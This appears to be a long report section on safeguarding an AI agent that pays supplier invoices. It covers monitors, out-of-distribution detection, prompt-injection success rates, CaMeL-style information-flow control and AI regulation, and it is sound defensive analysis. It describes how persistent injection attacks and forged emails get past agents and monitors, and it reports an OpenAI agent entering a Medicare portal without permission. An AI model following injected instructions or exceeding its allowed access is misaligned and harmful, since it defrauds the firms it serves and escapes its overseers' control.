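A company might gain more by spending money on a better first model than by adding a second. Fortuna and Bertalanič's results support this. Combining five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies of each model, but did no better than a team of copies of the best of the five. Across all the five-model combinations they tried, the models' average accuracy predicted the team's error almost perfectly, and the correlation between the models' errors hardly mattered.

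But those results are about combining answers, which isn't a monitor's job. In a vote or an average, a weak model can spoil a good model's answer. A monitor that can only hold payments can't turn a correct payment into a theft, so the worst it can do is delay the payment or miss an error. If an answer in the Colombian test had been accepted only when all 15 models agreed, at most 5% of the accepted answers would have been wrong, about half the best model's error rate. But the models disagreed on two-thirds of the questions, and a person would have had to answer those.

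One monitor built on a different model is more practical. Suppose it misses 30% of the agent's errors, while a monitor built on the agent's own model misses 60%. The monitor on the different model then lets through 30 wrong payments in every 10,000, which is half as many as with the shared model but six times as many as the company expected when it assumed a 5% miss rate. Using a different model is therefore worthwhile if the extra cost is modest, provided the company calculates its losses from the measured miss rate of 30% rather than the assumed 5%.

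A fixed rule should share fewer errors with the agent than any second language model does. The rule that no payment may go to an unconfirmed account doesn't depend on what the email says, so a persuasive email can't make it fail. But if the rule and the agent rely on the same supplier database and someone corrupts the record of confirmations, both will accept the thief's account. Fixed rules also can't judge whether a new supplier's invoice looks strange, so a monitor that can is still useful to the company.

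### Staggered updates and shared limits

The model's supplier can keep an update from affecting every firm on the same day. It might first give the new version to five of the 500 firms for a week, and then to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. If the update contains a fault that appears immediately, the worst loss over three hours is €3 million instead of €300 million.

Testing an update at five of the 500 firms for a week works well for frequent faults but badly for rare ones. If a fault would strike each firm about once a week, the chance that at least one of the five sees it during the trial is over 99%. If it would strike each firm about once a year, the chance is only 9%, and the supplier will probably send the faulty update to everyone. A fraudster who discovers a weakness during the trial can also wait to exploit it until all the firms have the update. And if the update repairs a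 known weakness, the other 495 firms stay exposed for another week.

A combined limit for all the firms would cap the loss even if nobody knew the cause, much as market-wide trading halts do. Suppose all 500 firms use one bank, and each normally pays eight €400 invoices a day to suppliers that have just changed accounts, for a total of €1.6 million. The bank could allow €2 million a day in such payments and hold the rest until someone at each firm confirms them. Even if every firm's agent and monitor accepted the same forgery, no more than €2 million a day could reach recently changed accounts without that confirmation.

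In reality, the firms would use many banks, and each bank would need its own share of the limit or a way to exchange totals with the others. A fraudster could also use up the limit early in the morning with small forged invoices, and genuine suppliers with new accounts would then have to wait. For invoices due in several weeks, that delay is much easier to accept than a loss of €300 million.

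## Inputs that cannot be listed in advance

Combined limits and staggered updates work without anyone knowing what a bad email will look like. The fifth premise in the case for unconfirmed action asks for more. It requires that the evidence covers the conditions met in use, or that the system recognises those conditions as outside it. Tomorrow's email can differ from the invoice company's tests in three ways:

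- It contains familiar kinds of invoice in new proportions.
- It contains new kinds of invoice.
- Someone has written it to mislead the agent.

New proportions are the mildest problem because the company can correct for them. Say the agent wrongly pays one in 10,000 ordinary invoices and one in 100 invoices from suppliers that have just changed banks. If 1% of suppliers have just changed banks, the overall error rate is

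0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0002

or about one wrong payment every six working days. If a large bank closes and the share rises to 10%, the rate becomes 0.0011, which is nearly one wrong payment a day. The old tests still supply both error rates, so the company only has to count how many invoices of each kind arrive.

There is no error rate to reweight for a new kind of invoice. A supplier might send its first credit note, for €900 that it owes the company. An agent that has only seen invoices could pay the supplier €900 instead.

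An agent's error rate on misleading input depends on the attacker. An agent that falls for one forged email in 1,000 during tests may fall for nearly every one it receives once deployed, because a fraudster who finds a forgery that works will keep sending it.

### Where the domain ends

A program can check some conditions in the invoice agent's operational design domain (ODD) as easily as a car's sensors can detect rain. These include whether an invoice is in euros, the sender's address is on file and the order number exists.

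If the company also lets the agent answer "routine supplier queries", a person or a program has to read each message and judge whether it is routine, because no instrument can measure that. An email asking which bank account the company has on file may come from a supplier's bookkeeper or from a fraudster preparing a forgery. If a language model makes the judgement, the boundary is only as reliable as the model. The model will probably make its mistakes on messages that the agent also misreads, since models tend to share errors.

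Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a position paper for the 2024 SAFECOMP conference on computer safety, argue that the problem is more fundamental than measurement. Operating limits have traditionally worked for two reasons. Engineers can build physical components to work within a stated range, and human operators understand the environment much as the designers do, so they notice when the system has left that range. Neither reason applies to a machine-learning model, which handles its surroundings as arrays of numbers. Their example is an image-recognition model that labelled street art on a building as a bus. The scene was evidently outside the model's domain, although a designer would consider it well inside.

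On this argument, sensors can confirm that a car is inside the domain people wrote down, but not that it is inside the domain where its model works. The invoice company might similarly describe its domain as "invoices in English" and never discover that the agent misreads totals printed on a second page. Ryan and McDermid propose investigating the model to find where it actually works, then adding safeguards for the gaps. They admit that they don't know how feasible this is and report no experiment, but their argument shows why a carefully written domain can create false confidence.

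### Shrinking the set of unknown hazards

ISO 21448, a standard for carmakers published in 2022, deals with the *safety of the intended functionality*. It covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design can't cope with the situation, such as a camera facing a low sun. It also covers foreseeable misuse. The standard sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. The table applies this classification to the invoice agent.

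| | Harmless | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | An invoice in the usual layout | A forged change of bank details |
| Unknown | A new layout that the agent happens to read correctly | A credit note that the agent pays, before anyone has thought of it |

Engineers reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios by improving the design or restricting the system's use. They look for unknown ones through analysis, varied tests and experience on the road, and can then work on those they find. The standard requires evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low, but it doesn't require engineers to find every hazardous scenario.

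That is a more realistic aim than a complete list, but the company needs some idea of how much it hasn't seen. A formula that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on work by Alan Turing, gives a rough answer:

chance that the next item is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ items seen

If clerks sort the 20,000 invoices from the trial and find 50 kinds that appeared only once, the estimated chance that the next invoice is of a new kind is 50/20,000, or 0.25%. The company should expect about two such invoices every day, most of them harmless. The estimate depends on how finely the clerks sort, and it assumes that future invoices come from the same source as past ones.

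The invoice company's set of unknown hazards may not shrink, because closing off one kind of fraud gives fraudsters a reason to invent another. A car's engineers, by contrast, face roads that change slowly, and few people arrange traffic to defeat a particular car.

### Detecting what is unfamiliar

A system does not need a complete list of inputs in advance if it can recognise an unfamiliar input and hand it to a clerk. Researchers call this recognition *out-of-distribution detection*. A detector learns only from familiar examples, and must then distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

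Zhen Fang and colleagues proved in 2022 that no method can reliably detect unfamiliar inputs in every setting. The longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), defines success as getting ever closer to the best achievable error rate as the number of familiar examples grows, whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be. This is impossible if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. The invoice company faces this overlap because a forged email can match a genuine one word for word, and a detector that reads only the text cannot tell who sent it.

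Detection can fail even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. The familiar examples don't show where the unfamiliar inputs will lie, so some unfamiliar inputs may fall on the wrong side of any boundary the detector draws. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) extends this negative result to a weaker definition of success, although detection becomes possible in some cases where it was impossible under the stricter definition.

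Fang and colleagues also show that detection can work under certain conditions, for example when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in content and style. They conclude that engineers need different detectors for different settings. A detector could probably recognise a restaurant menu in the invoice mailbox as unfamiliar, but a forged invoice is harder to detect because the forger has made it resemble a real one.

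*Conformal prediction*, a statistical method, appears to offer a firmer guarantee. In its usual form, it gives a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The company could use a related test for unfamiliar invoices:

1. Give each of 999 past invoices a score for how unusual it is.
2. Score the new invoice in the same way.
3. Send it to a clerk if it is among the ten most unusual of the 1,000.

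The test then sends at most 1% of familiar invoices to a clerk, or about eight a day, however crude the score is. This holds only if the new invoice is *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that every order in which the 1,000 invoices could have arrived is equally likely. A change in the mix of suppliers breaks this condition. Statisticians can correct for that change if they know the new proportions, but not for a kind of invoice missing from the sample. The guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't ensure that the test catches any particular share of unfamiliar invoices, and a forger will try to make a fake invoice score like an ordinary one.

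Bensalem and colleagues point out that detectors of unfamiliar text don't determine whether the system is inside its ODD. Even a perfect detector would have this limitation, because an invoice with a new logo may look unfamiliar but be safe to pay, while an ordinary invoice may arrive when the purchasing system is returning incomplete orders.

### Whether models know when to abstain

Instead of adding a detector, the company could rely on the agent to say when it doesn't know. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on questions from 20 datasets, including some with false premises, missing details or unknown answers. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer. Extra training in reasoning made models worse at it, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. A carefully written instruction helped but didn't solve the problem.

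Those models are now old, and they may have had more information than their answers revealed. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models detect internally that a problem has no solution but answer it anyway. If so, training could make the agent report what it already detects. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) trains a model to give the literal answer "I don't know", which a program can recognise without a second model to interpret it. That would suit the invoice agent, whose software could send every such case to a clerk.

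The company has to deal with forged invoices as well as unanswerable questions. An agent can detect that an invoice has no order number, but a good forgery has no missing information to detect. The agent's confidence may even be highest on the best forgeries.

### How often hidden instructions succeed

Prompt injection is the most closely measured kind of misleading input. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from late 2025, and 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attackers had the advantage of seeing the agent's conversation and knowing which action they had to cause, but most attacks also had to leave no sign in the agent's final answer, which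 made success harder.

A per-attempt success rate is a poor measure of the risk from a persistent attacker. If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives more recent figures, comparing the company's new model, Beam, with ten others. One fixed attack succeeded in between 0% and 45% of runs, depending on the model. Beam failed in 3.1% of runs on one set of tasks and 3.6% on another. A short instruction to treat the results of tool calls as data reduced these rates to 0.3% and 0%. Reflection AI ran these tests itself, and the attack didn't adapt to the model or the instruction. The security firm Gray Swan used an automated attacker that could make up to 200 attempts per scenario. Few attempts succeeded, but repeated attempts could still succeed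 in most scenarios.

Resistance to attacks in one setting also may not carry over to another. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026), none of 140 attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 succeeded on multi-step web tasks. On a related test for coding agents, attacks on the same models succeeded up to 100% of the time. A supplier's low attack success rate for web browsing is therefore weak evidence that an agent that reads invoices will resist attacks.

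### Limiting actions instead of inputs

The company still cannot claim that its tests cover every input the agent will receive, or that the agent will recognise the ones they miss. The main response is to limit what an unforeseen input can cause. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) states a strict version of this principle, that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

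Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* is a simpler version for developers. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with outsiders.

The invoice agent has all three properties because it reads email from anyone, sees suppliers' bank details and makes payments. To follow the rule, the company would have to remove one of these properties, but the agent can't do its job without reading invoices. The company could instead divide the work so that the component that reads emails can't make payments.

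CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, divides the work in this way. It uses *information-flow control*, which tracks where each piece of data came from and restricts where it may go. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain the design and extend it. For the invoice company, it would work like this:

1. A *privileged* model reads the company's request, such as "pay today's invoices that match an open order", but none of the emails. It writes a plan as a short program.
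2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs something from an email, a *quarantined* model reads the email and returns only the requested values, such as an order number. This model has no tools.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may see it. Anything it calculates from that value inherits the restrictions.
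5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's rules and allows or refuses the call.

A hidden instruction to pay at once reaches only the quarantined model, which can't pay anyone. It could still make that model return a false value, so the design needs labels as well as separation. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a rule that forbids sending money if the recipient or the amount comes from untrusted text. The invoice company could follow this rule by taking the account from the supplier's record and the amount from its own order. It would use the email only to find the order and check that the amounts agree.

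Their extension checks the plan before any tool runs. For instance, it can reject a plan that might leave an incident open or isolate a computer from the network without approval. The company could require every plan to end with each invoice either paid or passed to a clerk. A monitor that can only halt the agent can't enforce this requirement. The check is conservative about loops, so it can also reject some safe plans.

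This changes what the fifth premise has to cover. Nobody can list every email that might arrive, but the company can test the payment system's release rule completely. If the records the rule relies on are sound and no email can alter them, those tests apply to every email, including kinds nobody has imagined. An email can then influence only which permitted payments the agent requests.

### The cost in unfinished work

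Restrictions also stop agents from completing some legitimate tasks, and estimates of the loss vary widely. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites a completion rate of 67% for CaMeL on AgentDojo, a standard set of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. In an adapted run for *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the design that paper proposes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 37.5% of banking tasks with its data-flow rules switched on, about half its rate with them off. Both low figures come from teams presenting a competing design. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) claims only a "modest loss in utility" for another design, FIDES, but that assessment comes from its developers.

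*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on 112 professional tasks carried out by teams of agents. CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The tests included no data-flow rules, so a company that adds rules about payments may see a larger drop.

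A loss of 13.4 points would send about 107 of the day's 800 invoices to clerks, who would need nearly nine hours to handle them at five minutes each. The invoice company might lose less. CaMeL's privileged model has to write a program for data it hasn't seen, and it often needs the format of each tool's results in advance. The company does the same job every day, so its engineers could write the plan once, test it and reuse it.

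The protection also weakens when agents pass work to each other. For example, one agent might read suppliers' emails and send a summary to another that updates records. Even if each uses CaMeL, the second agent treats the summary as its trusted instructions, so text from an email can direct it. Peters-Gill and colleagues prevent this by sending instructions and data through separate channels, with software that refuses any instruction containing a tool's output. Averaged over five models, the attacks in their test succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent using CaMeL on its own, and never with separate channels. GPT-5.5 also resisted every attack without these protections, so the test may be too easy to show what a determined attacker could do.

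### A false invoice that breaks no rule

A supplier on file has an open order for 100 chairs at €40 each. It delivers 60 but emails an invoice for all 100. The email contains no hidden instruction, the supplier owns the confirmed account, and the €4,000 total matches the order and is below the cap. The agent follows its plan exactly, and the company overpays by €1,600.

Information-flow control can't prevent this because it tracks where a value came from, not whether a claim is true. The account and the amount both come from the company's own records, as the payment rule requires. The email only triggers a step already in the plan, paying for an order once its invoice arrives. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *branch steering* and accept that their design allows it, since a plan that never responded to its inputs would be useless.

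The remedy is to check another fact from a source the supplier doesn't control. Accountants compare the order and the invoice with a record of what the warehouse received, and the payment system could require all three to agree. For services such as consulting, there is no delivery to count, so the employee who received the work would have to confirm it. That brings back some human confirmation, but the employee knows whether the work was done, which the agent can't establish from the email.

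Flow rules still make fraud considerably harder. Without them, anyone who can send an email might be able to redirect a payment. The rules limit fraud to suppliers with a confirmed account and an open order, who can claim no more than their orders are worth. The company knows who these suppliers are and can withhold their next payment or take them to court, which is rarely possible with an anonymous thief.

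### Narrow agents or general ones

Every part of this defence is easier if the agent has only one job. Doshi and colleagues accept less autonomy in exchange for guarantees, and argue that narrow agents are still useful to companies. They add that in some high-stakes settings it may be right not to use an agent at all. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* also deliberately gives up the agent's ability to perform arbitrary tasks.

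An agent with three tools can call them in 27 different three-step sequences, while an agent with 30 tools has 27,000. Analysts can consider each sequence only for the first agent. Saban's results also suggest that general agents are harder to test, because a company can test a narrow agent in the one setting where it will work but would need to test a general agent in every setting it might enter.

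The argument for general agents is that much office work can't be planned in advance. A supplier might write that it has merged with another firm, dispute last month's payment and attach two invoices, all in one email. A general agent could handle this, while a narrow one would pass it to a clerk. Stronger models also seem to lose less work under CaMeL's restrictions, so protecting a general agent may limit it less as models improve. And a company that replaces one general agent with ten narrow ones has to secure every connection between them.

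For invoices, the choice depends mostly on what share the narrow agent can't handle. If it passes 3% of them to clerks, that is 24 invoices a day, or two hours' work at five minutes each. If it passes on 20%, that is 160 invoices and more than thirteen hours' work, the same time as approving every payment at a minute each. The company can measure this share in its trial much more easily than it can measure how a general agent will respond to future emails.

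Giving an agent a single task limits what it does, but people can still send it any text, so it needs the account check, the caps and the warehouse's record of what arrived. A company that also wants a general assistant could let that assistant read widely and draft replies, while allowing only the single-task agent to request payments.

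## What current rules require of AI agents

As of December 2026, no AI law in the European Union or the United States prohibits the invoice company from letting its agent pay suppliers without human approval. Most of the rules that mention AI agents are guidance, drafts or laws that don't apply yet. The AI laws already in force mainly cover the firms that make the largest models.

Ordinary law still applies. If the agent pays a thief instead of a supplier, the company still owes the supplier. If the agent emails a sole trader's bank details to another supplier, European data protection law may require the company to tell the authorities within 72 hours.

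Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to compare the payee's name with the account number before a transfer and warn the payer if the two don't match. The agent can't influence this check, but the payer can ignore the warning, and business customers can opt out when they send payments in batches. The company would have to keep the check switched on and program its payment system to hold any payment that fails it.

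### High-risk uses under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as hiring, exam grading or credit scoring, or because it is part of a product that already needs outside safety approval, such as a medical device or a lift. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

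Paying suppliers isn't on the list, so the invoice agent would probably stay outside the high-risk rules after 2027. The amount of money it moves wouldn't change this, because the Act addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, not a company's own losses. But the company could unintentionally bring the agent under the rules by having it rate how well each clerk reviews payments, because using AI to evaluate workers is on the list.

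The Act divides the duties between the *provider*, which develops a system or puts its name on it, and the *deployer*, which uses it. A company that builds its own agent on a bought-in model can be both. For a high-risk system, the main duties would be:

| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Provider | Identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, reduce them, and test against thresholds set in advance |
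| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it logs events automatically |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it in a safe state |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, appoint competent overseers, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it if it presents a serious risk |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use |

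Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires people to confirm an agent's actions only for some uses of remote biometric identification, where two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Other high-risk agents could act without confirmation, provided people can oversee them effectively. The Act also calls for overseers to be aware that people tend to trust machines too much, although the evidence on reviewers suggests that awareness alone does little to prevent this.

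Article 9 is closer to a hazard analysis than to an operating envelope. It requires thresholds but doesn't set their values, so a provider could choose one wrong action in 1,000 or one in a million, but would have to defend the choice. Hsu and colleagues object that the Act leaves the reliability of a deployed agent unmeasured and requires human oversight without defining a scale of autonomy. European standards bodies are writing technical standards that could fill some of these gaps, and their slow progress was a main reason for the postponement.

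Since August 2025, one part of the Act has required suppliers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. These duties concern the model, so they don't limit how much the invoice company's agent may pay or set how quickly someone must be able to stop it.

### American banks and the footnote on agents

On 17 April 2026, three US federal banking regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, covers how banks should develop, validate and monitor the models behind their decisions. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to choose suitable controls for them through their own risk management.

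The guidance also excludes software that follows fixed rules without any statistical or economic theory behind it. If a large bank copied the invoice company's design, the guidance would cover how to validate an older statistical model that monitors payments by scoring them for fraud, but it would not cover the agent or the payment cap.

This exclusion has limited legal effect because the guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers, and supervisors won't criticize a bank solely for departing from it. Regulators can still act if poor management of a model leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice. A bank's agent that trades shares also remains subject to the market access rule, which requires limits on orders regardless of what kind of program sends them.

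Some of the guidance would suit agents well. If a bank urgently needs a model before anyone has validated it, the Federal Reserve suggests limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. It also advises banks to assess the combined risk from models that share data, assumptions or methods, since one problem could affect them all at once. An agent and a monitor built on the same language model raise a similar concern, although the advice concerns models within one bank.

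Mike Hsu, first author of the paper on agent reliability profiles, led one of the three agencies as Acting Comptroller of the Currency. Hsu and colleagues warn that if an agent causes serious harm before regulators have a shared way to describe such systems, the response will probably be crude and hold back useful agents too. The agencies' caution is understandable, because detailed rules written in April 2026 could already be out of date. The agencies promised to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI "in the near future", according to the law firm Davis Polk's *Visual memo key changes under federal banking agencies revised model risk*. In July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

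Banks in the EU have firmer duties, which apply whether or not the software is AI. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, financial firms must test their plans for technology failures at least once a year. They must also have a plan for leaving any technology supplier that supports a critical function, and consider whether they depend too heavily on one supplier. A bank whose clerks could no longer take over from an agent might discover this in a compulsory test. The invoice company has no such duty because it isn't a financial firm.

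### Singapore's checkpoint before each action

Unlike the American agencies, Singapore includes agents in its general guidance for finance. On 7 October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk. They cover all financial institutions and forms of AI, including agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Institutions should meet the expectations on oversight and risk management by 7 October 2027, and those on controls during a system's life a year later.

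Financial institutions will need an inventory of their AI systems that records each system's approved uses and who is accountable for it. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) reports that risk assessments should consider how much autonomy a system has and what would happen if it performed badly. Basic policies are enough for low-impact uses such as proofreading emails.

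Institutions also remain accountable for AI that they buy. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026) reports that institutions should consider limiting, suspending or replacing this AI if they can't reduce its risks to a level they accept. MAS plans to consult in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance. Its guidelines aren't legally binding, but MAS can consider poor compliance when it supervises an institution.

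MAS and a group of financial and technology companies had already published a more specific design in July 2026. It is called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, or SAFR, and it places a checkpoint between an agent's decision and the action. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) describes its parts, which would work roughly like this for the invoice agent:

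1. The agent submits a record of the payment it wants to make, its reason and its evidence. SAFR calls this record the *governance envelope*, which is different from an operating envelope.
2. The system checks that the request comes from a registered agent.
3. It retrieves the controls that apply, which may come from company policy, regulations or the user's instructions.
4. A *disposition engine* compares the payment with those controls and chooses to deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe it.
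5. An audit log records the decision in a form that reveals any later tampering.

With suitable controls, the engine would deny a payment to an unconfirmed account, escalate a €12,000 invoice to a clerk and execute an ordinary €400 payment. This is much like the release rule in the company's payment system, plus an identity check and a permanent record. Companies have already applied SAFR to payments and treasury work.

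The checkpoint can't make weak evidence stronger. If the agent's evidence for a new bank account is a forged email, the record will accurately show that the agent relied on it, and the payment will go through unless one of the controls requires independent confirmation. The company's own rule on changed accounts would still provide most of the protection.

Hsu and colleagues add that when a company doesn't publish a statement of what its agent may do, outsiders can't inspect the limits that runtime controls enforce. They see their own profiles as a way to provide that statement. SAFR imposes no duties for now. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes in *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect, and that it doesn't indicate what future guidance will contain.

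### Voluntary guidance for any company

The invoice company isn't a bank, so Singapore's other framework fits it better. In January 2026 the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched voluntary guidance for any organisation that deploys agents. Crowdfund Insider's *Singapore Launches Governance Framework for Agentic AI at Davos* (2026) lists its four areas:

- limits on an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data
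- human oversight through approval checkpoints
- technical controls, including testing and restricted system access
- transparency and training for the people who use the agent

The first and third of these match the operating envelope and the software limits around it. The approval checkpoints are more doubtful because reviewers miss many errors. Computer Weekly reports that IMDA calls the framework a "living document" and is writing separate guidelines for testing agents. In October 2026 the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026).

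The American equivalent, the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is also voluntary. It helps an organisation decide who is responsible for AI risks and how to manage them. But Hsu and colleagues point out that it contains no metric or threshold for reliability and lacks the concepts of autonomy, action and operating domain. In March 2026 NIST also published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), which deals with the difficulties of monitoring but doesn't set a standard that a monitor has to meet.

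A company can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, if an outside auditor confirms that it has a well-structured management system. The auditor does not certify any particular agent, so the invoice company could hold a certificate while its €5,000 cap was switched off.

### Aviation's proposal for a declared domain

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further towards requiring a stated envelope, but only in a proposal. NPA 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, contains draft specifications for trustworthy AI. The AI Act requires the EU to take the Act's high-risk duties into account when it writes aviation rules, but doesn't apply them directly to aircraft. The proposal is part of that rule-writing. EASA wants to start with the areas of aviation listed in the Act and may extend the same framework to others.

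In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) says developers should have evidence that their systems work safely within a "declared operational domain". The evidence includes robustness tests, version control and a link to the aircraft's safety assessment. Once a system is in use, regulators should ask how its operator would detect worsening performance, changes in the data, misuse and unexpected behaviour.

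EASA also proposes that AI tools used by aviation organisations be formally qualified, to a standard that matches the risk, if people rely on their output without a full, independent check. Tools whose output is checked this way may not need qualification. The invoice agent would need qualification under this proposal, because no program can fully verify its payments.

EASA says that a person "in the loop" also needs training, alerts, and a workable way to override the system and recover. Its highest level of automation allows a system to operate with little or no human intervention, so in principle the framework allows action without human confirmation. It is less clear that this covers language-model agents, since EASA listed large language models among the emerging technologies for discussion at a conference in September 2026. EASA had also planned a second proposal for 2026, to apply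 the draft specifications in particular areas of aviation, but its September paper doesn't mention one.

### The Medicare portal and the reporting clock

Reporting rules can help other organisations protect themselves only if reports arrive in time. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI knew about it in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

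At least 44 of those days passed before OpenAI knew. It then took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government, depending on when in August it found out. Most reporting deadlines cover only this second period, because they start when a company discovers an incident.

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that, between them, require developers of the most powerful models to report incidents and undergo outside audits. California's law has applied since January 2026 and gives a developer 15 days from discovery to report a *critical safety incident*, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets the usual deadline at 72 hours. OpenAI's notice would have missed a 72-hour deadline whichever day in August OpenAI discovered the incident. It would have met a 15-day deadline only if OpenAI discovered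 the incident on or after 26 August.

The Medicare case might not have counted under California's law anyway. The law mainly covers incidents that kill or injure people, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. An agent that enters a government portal without injuring anyone probably falls outside the definition, unless it deceived OpenAI while doing so. Reports under the law also go to California's emergency services office, not to the agency that runs Medicare.

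The drawback of a shorter deadline is that a company may know very little after 72 hours, so its first report may be wrong. The UN's driving regulations address this by requiring a prompt notice first and fuller reports later. But a deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened the 44 days before discovery. To shorten that period, a rule has to make companies look for incidents, as Article 72 of the AI Act will for high-risk systems. A duty to report without a duty to monitor can even favour a company that looks less carefully, because it discovers incidents later and therefore has longer to report them.

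None of the three state laws covers the invoice company, which only uses a model. If its agent started to accept forged emails, the company would probably ask its bank and the model's supplier for help, but these laws would not require it to report the problem.

### What the rules leave to the deployer

The table compares what the main rules ask for. Their legal force varies a great deal.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Stated envelope | Monitor | Fallback |
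|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Law, from December 2027 | Intended purpose and limits, in the instructions | Logs, human oversight and analysis of performance | A safe way to stop, with backup systems as an option |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act | Law in force for EU financial firms | Nothing specific to agents | Detection of unusual activity | Yearly tests of continuity plans |
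| MAS guidelines | Guidance, from October 2027 | Approved uses, in an inventory | Monitoring in proportion to the risk | Contingency plans for bought-in AI |
| SAFR | Voluntary | Mandates and controls that software can check | A checkpoint before each action | Denial or escalation of single actions |
| EASA's framework | Proposal | Declared operational domain | Monitoring in service | Human override and recovery |
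| SR 26-2 | Guidance that excludes agents | None for agents | None for agents | None for agents |

A stated envelope is the most common requirement, although it is often only a description of the intended use. The invoice company could satisfy several of these rules by writing "pays approved supplier invoices", which doesn't cover amounts, hourly limits or changed accounts. The market access rule is stricter because it requires software to enforce the broker's limits.

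Most rules call for some monitoring, but none clearly requires a company to show that its monitor and its agent fail on different inputs. A second copy of the agent's language model could count as a monitor under most of them. Owners of nuclear reactors, by contrast, have to explain why a fault that disables the main system is unlikely to disable the backup.

Only the Digital Operational Resilience Act clearly requires regular tests of a fallback. For listed uses such as hiring, the AI Act will require a way to stop the system safely, but that doesn't ensure anyone is available to do the work afterwards. No AI rule requires the invoice company to check in advance whether its clerks could keep up.

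There are good reasons to let each company set its own numerical limits. A €5,000 cap that suits one business would send nearly every invoice at another to a clerk, and a regulator couldn't easily choose one figure for both. This approach works best when the company also bears the loss, and less well when an agent puts suppliers on hold or leaks their bank details, since the suppliers bear much of the harm and have no say in the limits.

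None of these rules caps the combined losses of firms whose agents share a model, and no company can set a limit for all the others. Article 72 comes closest, requiring providers of high-risk systems to analyse, where relevant, how those systems interact with other AI systems. EU authorities can also inspect technology suppliers they have designated as critical to the financial sector. Neither provision would limit payments if 500 invoice agents accepted the same forged email. The firms' bank could set a combined limit, but only if it chose to write one into its contracts.
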